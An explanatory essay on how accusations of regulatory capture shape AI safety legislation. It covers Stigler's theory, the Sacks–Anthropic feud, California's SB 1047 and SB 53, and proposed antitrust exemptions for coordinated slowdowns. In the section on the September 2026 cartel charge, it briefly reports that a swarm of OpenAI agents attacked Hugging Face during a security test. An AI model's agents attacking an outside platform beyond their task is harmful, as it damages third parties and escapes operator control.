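# How accusations of regulatory capture shape which AI safety rules can pass

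## What regulatory capture means and what the accusation claims

Regulatory capture occurs when rules, or the officials who write and enforce them, come to serve the industry they govern, or some firms in it, instead of the public. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, airlines, trucking and broadcasting. Since 2023, when legislators in Washington, Brussels and several American states were drafting safety rules for the most capable AI systems, regulatory capture has become a standard accusation in debates over those rules. Opponents of a bill say that its real beneficiaries are OpenAI, Anthropic and the other leading companies. Supporters answer that companies and their investors are instead using their influence to weaken or block the rules.

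A capture accusation is a public claim that a proposed rule, or the opposition to it, serves a company's commercial interest. Even a false accusation can change what legislators are able to pass, so whether it had that effect is a separate question from whether companies have captured the rule.

### The economics behind the term

*The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler, is the usual starting point for discussions of regulatory capture. Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, and that the rules then work mainly for the industry's benefit. Most people at the time saw regulation as protection for the public that sometimes went wrong. Only the state can lawfully coerce, so an industry with enough political power will try to use that ability for its own ends. It may want subsidies, limits on new competitors, help in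 fixing prices, or measures against substitute products, as when butter producers want margarine suppressed.

Stigler thought limits on entry were usually worth more to an industry than cash subsidies, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed one new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. From such cases Stigler hypothesized that every industry with the power to control entry will seek to do so. The complaint that AI safety rules would shut out start-ups derives from this hypothesis. It fits less well with Stigler's finding that small firms often get more from the political process than their market share would predict. Under the first American oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8 percent.

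Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers now treat the two as nearly synonymous. A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and gives the sentence about industries acquiring regulation as the main example.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) added an account of how such rules win public support. Yandle had joined the federal government expecting to teach regulators some economics, and was surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared losing the costly rules he wanted to remove. His example was the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for it on moral grounds, and bootleggers support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day. Yandle thought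 such arrangements do best where there is a widely shared public concern whose "solution" also moves money from one group to another.

In the AI version of the story, safety advocates are the Baptists and the leading companies are the bootleggers. The analogy explains how such a coalition could form, but it doesn't settle whether the rule is good, since the Baptists may be right about drink even if the bootleggers profit from the law. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarizes an essay in which Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's model, makes a related point. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and large companies bear that cost more easily than small ones. The same was true of the banking rules that Congress passed in 2010, after which many smaller banks left the market. Rules of this kind may improve safety on balance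 and still favor big firms.

### What it takes to show capture

Carpenter and Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) sets the most careful standard of proof. It defines capture as a result or process in which regulation is repeatedly turned from the public interest toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture therefore needs an account of the public interest specific enough to be proved wrong, evidence that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and evidence that the industry intended the shift, acted to bring it about, and plausibly caused a good part of it.

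Most accusations fall well short of this. Some rest on motive, and Carpenter and Moss answer these with a line from the novelist P. D. James: "Every death was a suspicious death if one looked only at motive." Others rest on benefit, on the reasoning that a firm helped by a rule must have arranged it. But every policy leaves somebody better off. Even a frank document can prove less than it seems to. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission, because it could be made useful to the railroads. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it records only one interested man's forecast of how the commission would behave.

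Stigler's own statistics have the same limitation. He compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s and found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads ran longer hauls and so were less threatened by trucking, and where the roads were better. He took this as a sign that economic interests had shaped the limits. But he had included road quality as a proxy for the public's concern about highway damage, so the pattern also fits a legislature that weighed the public's interest along with the others. Carpenter and Moss (2014) say in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter of the same book, that few studies have separated capture from explanations of this sort.

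Their standard is demanding, and they accept that it will miss some real cases, so failing to prove capture doesn't rule it out. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests make a rule less beneficial, but the public is still better off than with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced entirely. So even when capture is proven, it may be better to amend the rule than to veto it.

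In AI, the hardest requirement for showing capture is defining the public interest. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that we look at the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld, and ask whether industry has pulled policy away from them. That works poorly when the dispute is over whether to have a statute at all. Someone who expects advanced AI to cause catastrophes will think an expensive safety test is worth the money, while someone who thinks the danger is remote will see it as a barrier to competition. They can agree on every fact about lobbying and still disagree about capture. Looking at motives doesn't settle the disagreement, because there are self-interested motives on both sides of the same bill. A leading company may gain from a law that burdens its rivals, and a start-up's investors may gain from having no law.

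### Four charges under one name

People who say "regulatory capture" about AI may mean any of four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The most familiar accusation, the entry-barrier charge, is that leading companies seek safety rules to keep rivals out. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made it against Anthropic in October 2025. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) makes an academic version of the charge, citing Stigler. It argues that a few large technology firms gain a lot from a badly designed law while everyone else loses a little, so the large firms put more effort into shaping it. To prove the charge, an accuser would have to show three things, none of which is established by a company's public endorsement of a bill: that the rule reaches firms that could realistically compete, that it burdens them more than its safety purpose requires,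 and that the leading companies pressed for the burdensome part and got it.

The opposite charge, that the rules are too weak, is that companies use their access to make sure that whatever passes will not bind them. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and say that much, perhaps most, of the recent argument about capture has concerned it. They suggest that one reason to expect it is that firms can agree more easily on lower costs for all of them than on barriers that help some and hurt the rest. The best evidence would be a comparison of a bill's successive drafts with the companies' letters and lobbying records. An accuser would also need to show that the changes hurt the public, since some amendments that companies request correct real mistakes.

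A third charge is that venture capital firms oppose nearly all AI rules and present this as a defense of small companies. Readers can test it by checking what a bill's text would require of a small company, whether the firms' opposition softened once legislators exempted small companies, and whether the firms have ever supported a binding rule. A sincere belief that new technology needs few new laws is not capture. Dickinson holds roughly that belief, and anyone who disputes it has to address the argument for it.

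The last charge is that advocacy groups act for a funder or for a company's rival. Carpenter and Moss accept that unions or activists can capture a rule just as an industry can. But a grant, or a donor who also owns shares in an AI company, shows only a motive. The group might hold the same position without the money, just as the Baptists in Yandle's example wanted the bars closed whether or not bootleggers paid them. Stronger evidence would be instructions from the funder, or a change of position that followed the funder's interest and made no sense for the group's stated cause.

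Two of these charges can be true of the same law. A license that is expensive to obtain but requires little of its holder would keep newcomers out while barely constraining incumbents. Olney expected something similar from the railway commission, which he thought would supervise the railroads almost entirely in name and shield them from hostile legislation.

### Terms that recur in the bills

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Legislators use it as a rough proxy for how capable, and so how dangerous, the model may be. A coverage threshold is the level of compute, cost, revenue or spending above which a law applies, and many American bills set theirs at 10^26 operations. The state laws define a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold, and a "large" frontier developer as one that also exceeds a revenue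 threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that one 2026 federal draft required more than $50 million in revenue even for the basic category. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, explains that fixed thresholds quickly become outdated because a model that is exceptional this year is soon an ordinary one that smaller firms can build.

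An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, commonly by fine-tuning (training the model further). Ball observes that developers of these models cannot guarantee that their safeguards will survive, since a user can often remove them with very little computing power. A law that demanded such a guarantee would therefore burden these developers more than companies that keep their models on their own servers.

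Licensing requires a developer to get official approval before it trains or releases a model. A third-party audit is a lighter requirement, in which an outside body checks whether the developer follows the law or its own safety commitments.

Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a preemption clause that would have stopped states from placing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier AI. A sunset clause ends a law, power or agency on a set date unless legislators renew it.

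### The parties and the main bills

The incumbents are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The first three earn most of their AI revenue from models whose weights they don't release, while Meta became known in AI for its open-weight models. The most prominent investor is Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in OpenAI and many AI start-ups. The advocacy groups include Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which both sponsored California's first frontier AI bill. Each stands to gain or lose money or influence from the outcome.

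The main measures, with two presidential orders among them, are these:

- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which requires reports from developers of models above 10^26 operations. President Trump revokes it in January 2025.
- February 2024: State senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes it in September.
- August 2024: The European Union's AI Act enters into force. Its duties for general-purpose models apply from August 2025.
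- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, Wiener's second frontier bill. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal propose compulsory federal testing before release, in a bill that Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act.
- June 2026: The White House issues an order on advanced AI, and OpenAI publishes its own plan for a federal law the next day. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have a draft Great American AI Act in circulation at about the same time, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.
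- July 23, 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists with three sponsors from each party. The same day Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act, under which, as Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) explains, developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to shut them down.
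- November 19, 2026: Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer publish the outline of a bipartisan safety bill.
- Early December 2026: The three release it as a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would create a licensing system, and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act are also before Congress. None of the three would preempt stronger state laws, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report, and none has passed.

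## The case that safety rules protect the leading AI companies

People who argue that safety rules keep out new competitors usually start with the cost of compliance. A company under a safety law has to write a safety plan, hire people who can test its models, pay lawyers and perhaps an auditor, and report incidents to the government. Much of this work costs about the same whether the company has fifty employees or thousands. Large firms can therefore afford rules that small ones cannot, and may even welcome them.

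### How a rule can favor large firms

Suppose a law costs every company it covers $5 million a year. That is 0.05 percent of annual revenue for a firm that brings in $10 billion, but 12.5 percent for one that brings in $40 million. The smaller firm could have used that money to hire 20 engineers at $250,000 each.

Erick Erickson, a conservative commentator, makes this argument about audits in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). He would rather hold AI companies liable for harm, because liability grows with what a product does. He also faults Anthropic because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left product liability out of a long essay on AI safety. But liability can also be hard on small firms, since a large judgment that a bigger company would survive could bankrupt a start-up.

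Waiting for approval would also hurt small firms more than large ones. A start-up with one model and enough cash for 18 months would use up a sixth of its money during a three-month review, with nothing new to sell. An incumbent waiting just as long would keep earning from the models it already sells.

Large companies also have better access to regulators. Legislators and agency staff seldom know enough about frontier models to write technical rules alone, so they ask the people who build them. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes this reliance on the regulated firms as the main route to capture and says incumbents often write the rules. This can happen without bad faith. A company with a policy staff in Washington will naturally recommend the tests it already runs, and officials may never hear from a small developer who would have suggested cheaper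 ones.

The arithmetic only matters for companies that the law covers. If a law exempted firms with less than $500 million in revenue, the burden in the example could never exceed 1 percent of revenue. Revenue is also a poor guide to what an AI start-up can spend. A company that had raised $1 billion to train a frontier model would spend 0.5 percent of that sum on compliance. Mills (2026) observes in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that the price and scarcity of advanced chips already stop most start-ups before they reach any legal cost, so compliance may not be what keeps newcomers out. The fixed costs of a safety rule could still entrench large firms. To show that a particular bill does this, a critic would need to know which smaller companies it covers and roughly what its duties would cost them, which Erickson does not estimate.

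### From Andreessen's essay to the "DMV for AI"

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, made the capture argument years before anyone wrote an AI safety bill. In 2014 he called Utah's attempt to ban Zenefits, an insurance and payroll start-up that his firm had backed, a "classic example of regulatory capture" (a16z, *How ‘Regulatory Capture’ Benefits Incumbents… and Hurts Consumers*, 2014). He applied the argument to AI in a June 2023 essay, a few weeks after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate committee that the government license the most capable models. Andreessen wanted big AI companies to build as fast as they could, but not to gain a government-protected cartel through "incorrect claims of AI risk" (The Decoder, *Will AI save the world?*).

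Andreessen applied Yandle's "Baptists and bootleggers" theory to AI, changing its original setting to Prohibition (Fortune, 2023). In his account, the AI bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if the government approved a few suppliers and shut out start-ups and open-source projects. He thought bootleggers usually get what they want from their alliances with Baptists. His own firm stood to gain if legislators agreed with him, although its stake in OpenAI gave it mixed interests.

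Two prominent AI researchers made similar charges. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. Around the same time, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of lobbying to capture the regulation of their industry. He warned that if they succeeded, a handful of companies would control AI. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies, and LeCun's employer was giving away the weights of its models, so both had something to lose from the rules they opposed.

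On October 14, 2025, about two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, was replying on X to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. He also held the company chiefly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

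Amodei answered a week later with a long statement. He said that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense, and that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The point about customers applies only to start-ups that build products on Anthropic's Claude models, but Sacks's charge is most serious when it concerns start-ups that compete with Anthropic by training their own frontier models.

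Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, notes that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to back SB 53. This weakens the theory that incumbents as a group wanted the law to protect them from competition, since OpenAI, Google and Meta would have enjoyed the same protection. Anthropic may still have wanted a law that would cost it less than it cost its rivals, but a critic would have to show that the costs differed. Hoffman, who publicly defended Anthropic, has a financial interest in the company because his venture firm has invested in it.

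The most useful outside opinion on motive comes from a technology journalist. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". This is one reporter's impression, and even if it is right, a sincere person can still propose a rule that happens to enrich his company.

Sacks later stopped relying on motive. On a March 27, 2026 podcast, which the conservative site MRC Free Speech America quotes, he complained that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", in which companies would need federal approval before releasing a new model or selling AI chips abroad. He accepted that Anthropic might be acting out of ideology, but he still called it a form of regulatory capture because it created "moats that new entrants will not be able to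 overcome". This argument predicts what a rule would do. It doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires intent on the industry's part, but in one respect it is the better argument, because anyone can check it against a bill without knowing Amodei's motives.

The quarrel resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast co-hosted by Sacks that people he trusted had heard Amodei suggest Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this nonsense. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes how Sacks repeated the capture charge and Amodei defended himself on X. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He said many of the rules it supported either exempted companies with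 low revenue or low training costs or applied only to the most advanced models. He also conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing.

Sacks replied that any new agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licenses and are notorious for their lines. He argued that models would have to wait for testing and approval, and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same constraints. This shifts the argument from cost to delay. Exemptions answer the cost argument for the companies they leave out, but they would not shorten the wait for a newcomer that built a frontier model. Such a company would come under the rules just as it became a serious rival, and probably with less money than the incumbents.

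Kahn mostly sides with Amodei. He points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety and labor rules, and that although chains probably find compliance easier, the public is still better off with the rules. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weaker evidence about a market with only a handful of leading firms, where losing one potential challenger would matter more than losing one restaurant.

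### The cartel charge of September 2026

The accusation took a new form after *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to slow down together. Amodei argued that this was needed because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a security test. Under his plan, each frontier company would first give outside evaluators, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, the kind of access that employees have. He committed Anthropic to this step immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI could advance without checks, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

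Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support. He asked for government mediation or, in aphrase Mills quotes, "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Nine days after the essay, OpenAI called for international technical standards under American leadership. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were also reportedly planning their own standards body.

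A company that slows down alone can expect to lose customers to those that don't. If all the leading companies slow down at the same rate, none of them loses ground to the others. Amodei wrote that this would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and he meant this as the reason the plan could work. But antitrust law normally treats an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly as a restraint on competition, and his sentence could serve as evidence of such a restraint.

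Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop calling METR independent when it had close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Erickson, who reports this in an Alpena News column, considers Amodei's own request the best evidence for Sacks's view. Erickson argues that the head of a dominant firm wants the government involved in the conversation because he knows it would otherwise break the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. He also predicts that if Congress creates an approval process based on model size, Anthropic will win approval and start-ups will not. But such a process would ordinarily exempt smaller models, and most start-ups build small models or buy access to someone else's.

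Aidan Gomez is the chief executive of Cohere, which competes with the larger labs. According to Mills, he suspected that appeals to safety were cover for an attempt to suppress competition and let the dominant labs "define the rules and safety standards" for everybody. The privileged-access argument is stronger against that arrangement than against an ordinary statute, because the incumbents would be writing the standards themselves.

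Critics who favor regulation also distrusted the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that his company was winning the race and preparing to go public. Karpf objects to an industry policing itself. He also thinks leaving a few companies unregulated in a race for market share is the worst arrangement, a view very different from Sacks's.

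The cartel charge and the entry-barrier charge are less compatible than Erickson suggests. He says that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months and that the gap will close unless Washington keeps it open. But if only the leaders slowed down, their rivals would catch up sooner. The plan would protect the leaders only if it also held back the companies behind them, through a law or the kind of standards Gomez fears. Otherwise, customers would be the most likely to lose, because they would wait longer for better products.

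On September 18, four consumers filed a class action in California accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no internal documents and relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety fears are fake. They point out that Amodei said a waiver would be necessary, and that Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one. OpenAI's policy chief, they add, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. That reasoning would penalize a firm for asking openly whether its conduct was legal, though Altman's decision to go ahead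 without a waiver makes the companies' position harder to defend.

### What the antitrust exemption would permit

Congress was already considering an antitrust exemption when Amodei published his essay. Senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defense bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). On July 23, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Obernolte, Trahan, Lieu and Moran, the sponsors of the two House AI safety bills from the same day, all signed on to the House version (U.S. House of Representatives, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026).

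The senators present the bill as a defense against Chinese espionage. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) cites cyberattacks, model theft, and distillation, in which a rival copies a model cheaply by training on its answers. Described this way, the exemption sounds like permission to share warnings about hackers.

It would go further than that. Representative Bob Latta, who leads the House bill, offered an earlier version in June. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would have let companies exchange information or assistance about a covered security risk, in good faith and only for a security purpose. Separately, it would have let them do so to coordinate strategies for reducing such risks "via delaying". The Senate bill likewise allows them to coordinate "limited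 delays or restrictions" in response to defined security risks, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. For instance, two labs might agree to hold back a feature until they had closed a route that foreign hackers were using to copy their models.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) sets fairly strict conditions on coordination between companies. Price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and monopolization would remain illegal. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, and they would bear the burden of proof. They would also stay liable for acting in bad faith or coordinating on anything beyond the covered risks, and courts could stop conduct that harmed competition. Google and the advocacy group Encode support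 the bill.

The bill would not give companies general permission to limit the pace of frontier AI development. Schiff's office describes the covered risks in terms of adversaries who steal, distill or weaponize American models, and an industry-wide limit on progress because AI might escape human control would be hard to fit under that description. The bill also gives no one the power to set standards for other companies. Critics can fairly complain about secrecy, because the bill would shield what companies submit from public disclosure, and a start-up might never learn what its larger competitors had agreed to delay.

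The companies appear to have wanted more than the Banks-Schiff bill offers. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI firms approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them carry out a coordinated slowdown. The administration used the label "moat-digging" in response to that request, so it would be unfair to apply it to the Banks-Schiff bill, which is much narrower.

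Lawyers disagree about whether even a narrow exemption is necessary. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports the bill on the grounds that uncertainty about the law can deter companies from legitimate work on security. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), published in March before the senators introduced the bill, argued that policymakers already had the tools to remove that deterrent. In 2023, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law allows. A full pause is a harder case, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that antitrust law might forbid one.

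In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement among AI firms to slow or coordinate new capabilities for safety. Most opposed a statutory exemption but were open to guidance from the antitrust agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had defended its ban on competitive bidding as a way to protect the public. The Court held that such a safety argument could not excuse a restraint on competition.

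A third respondent also opposed any exemption, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to keep AI safe and that the government should therefore regulate them in advance. Sacks rejects that too. He calls a joint slowdown a cartel if the companies arrange it themselves and regulatory capture if an agency enforces it, so a company could slow down only on its own. Amodei argues that commercial competition makes slowing down alone too costly for any company to sustain.

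## The case that the accusation is used to stop regulation

Sacks objects both to companies agreeing on limits and to an agency imposing them, and supporters of safety bills consider this typical. They argue that the capture accusation comes mostly from firms and investors who would benefit from having no rules, and that it often relies on claims that the bills' text contradicts. Readers can check the first point against what the companies did and the second against the bills.

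### What the companies did

During the fight over SB 1047, opponents told Fortune (2024) that the bill could concentrate AI in the hands of a few rich companies. If that was likely, those companies should have lobbied for the bill. Wiener made this argument at a town hall in May 2024, where he said the big technology companies "have not been cheerleading for this bill, to put it mildly," according to Transformer's *Wiener*. He added that he had turned down advocacy groups who wanted developers to get a license before training models above a certain size. Licenses can keep newcomers out, so one might expect a bill written for incumbents to require them.

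The companies' letters support Wiener's argument. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Meta wrote that the bill would "deter AI innovation", and Google that it would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in August, arguing that frontier models were a federal matter. NVCA (2024), the venture capital industry's association, also wrote to oppose it. OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator all had registered lobbyists working on the bill, according to Ghaffary (2024).

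In July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it did not support the bill as it stood. After legislators adopted many of its amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that it was not certain, but that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs. Support was easier to find among the labs' staff. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed the bill.

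California's legislative committees publish lists of registered supporters and opponents, so the state's two frontier AI bills are fairly easy to compare. The registered positions below come from analyses by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024, 2025). OpenAI's and Andreessen Horowitz's statements on the second bill come from a TechCrunch interview, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*.

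| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Told Newsom that labs should only have to meet federal standards |
| Google | Opposed | Not on the September list of registered positions |
| Meta | Opposed | Not on the September list of registered positions |
| Anthropic | "Support if amended" in July; cautiously favorable in August, without a formal endorsement | Supported |
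| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Suggested that some California AI bills might be unconstitutional |
| Trade associations | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed | Chamber of Progress opposed; the other three opposed unless amended |

After OpenAI came out against SB 1047, *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, a post on the forum LessWrong, challenged people to retract their predictions that the bill would give OpenAI a permanent monopoly. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thought OpenAI was behind the bill. But a company can oppose a law that would still help it against smaller rivals. Suppose a law would cost a leading company $20 million a year and drive out a competitor, whose customers would then bring the leader $15 million in extra profit. The leader would be $5 million worse off and would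 lobby against the law, even though the law would remove a competitor from the market. Opposition from incumbents is therefore good evidence that they did not seek the rule, which matters for Carpenter and Moss's test of intent, but much weaker evidence about what the rule would do.

OpenAI's reasons are also hard to determine. Wiener complained that its letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). A company may ask for federal rules because it wants one national standard, or because it expects Congress to pass something weaker or nothing at all. The LessWrong post proposed asking OpenAI whether it would support an identical federal bill.

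Companies' positions have also changed since 2024. Anthropic withheld its support for SB 1047 but later endorsed SB 53. OpenAI's chief executive suggested federal licensing in 2023, and the company published its own plan for a federal law in June 2026. A company's letter about one bill therefore doesn't reliably show which rules it would accept in another year or from another government.

Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53 gives critics some evidence for the accusation. It says the bill would formalize what Anthropic already does and create "a level playing field", and a company that already pays for safety work gains when its rivals have to pay too. But the letter also says that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft have adopted similar practices. The bill's revenue exemption spares smaller developers most of its duties, so any rivals facing large new costs would mainly be other big companies.

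The trade associations' record is more awkward for the opponents. In June 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of them, worried about SB 1047's impact on start-ups. Chamber of Progress said the bill would "entrench the largest incumbent players". In September 2025 the California Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected that SB 53's revenue exemption left out smaller developers. They argued that a small company could build a dangerous model, as China's DeepSeek had shown, and that the bill's requirements should depend on the model's risk, not the developer's size. They said they had held this view in 2024 too, and they could quote the governor's expert group, which had warned against thresholds based on company size.

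Their argument may be right, but acting on it would have placed more duties on small frontier developers. Anthropic had asked for the reverse in 2024. It wanted the state to be able to raise the compute and cost thresholds but not lower them, and it wanted fine-tuning to trigger the law only when a developer spent at least $10 million on it.

Exempting small companies seems to have done little to soften Andreessen Horowitz's opposition. At the town hall Wiener announced that SB 1047 would cover a newly trained model only if training it cost at least $100 million. In a letter that August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called the threshold "largely meaningless", because several start-ups it funded had raised more than that to train models. A year later SB 53 exempted far more companies, and the firm raised a constitutional objection to state laws that burden interstate commerce. Wiener (2024)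 also wrote that he had asked Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator for detailed proposals and received none. This suggests that protecting start-ups was not the firm's only reason for opposing the bills. Its opposition is equally consistent with a financial interest in having no state rules and with a sincere belief that states should not regulate AI development.

### What opponents got wrong about SB 1047

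Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published two days before Newsom's veto, compares four common claims with the bill's text. The first was that developers would have to prove their models could never cause a catastrophe. *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), for example, told legislators in June that developers would have to "guarantee" against misuse. The bill then required "reasonable assurance", which it said "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Legislators later replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied for centuries. Brookings thinks the misreading probably contributed to that change.

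The second claim, promoted by Y Combinator, was that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". The bill did require developers to make certain statements under penalty of perjury, but perjury in California means willfully stating something one knows to be false, so an honest forecast that turned out wrong would not qualify. Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers made the narrower and better argument that company officers would have to swear to uncertain estimates, such as how much harm a model might cause, and would fear that a prosecutor would second-guess them. Brookings acknowledges that some people worried about an ambitious prosecutor. Anthropic also asked legislators to drop the references to perjury, and they did.

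On the third claim, about a "kill switch", Brookings is less critical of the opponents. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, wrote that the bill's shutdown requirement would devastate open-source AI, since nobody can switch off copies that other people have downloaded. A June amendment applied the requirement to derivatives, including unmodified copies, only if they were "controlled by a developer". But the same clause also listed "a covered model" without that limit. Andreessen Horowitz pointed this out in its August letter, after Wiener had assured the firm that the amended text was "crystal clear". The final amendments extended the limit to covered models.

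The last claim, perhaps the most widespread according to Brookings, was that the bill applied to start-ups, small businesses and academics. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that it covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", and that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The first statement had some basis, because the June text set the fine-tuning threshold in computing operations and gave no dollar figure. But that threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the amount that brought a new model under the bill. The second was wrong, because the bill placed its duties on "developers", which it defined as those who had trained or fine-tuned a model above those thresholds. A small company that adapted Meta's Llama for its customers would have had no duties as a developer. Wiener also overstated his case when he said that start-ups weren't covered,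 since a start-up that spent $100 million training a very large model would have been.

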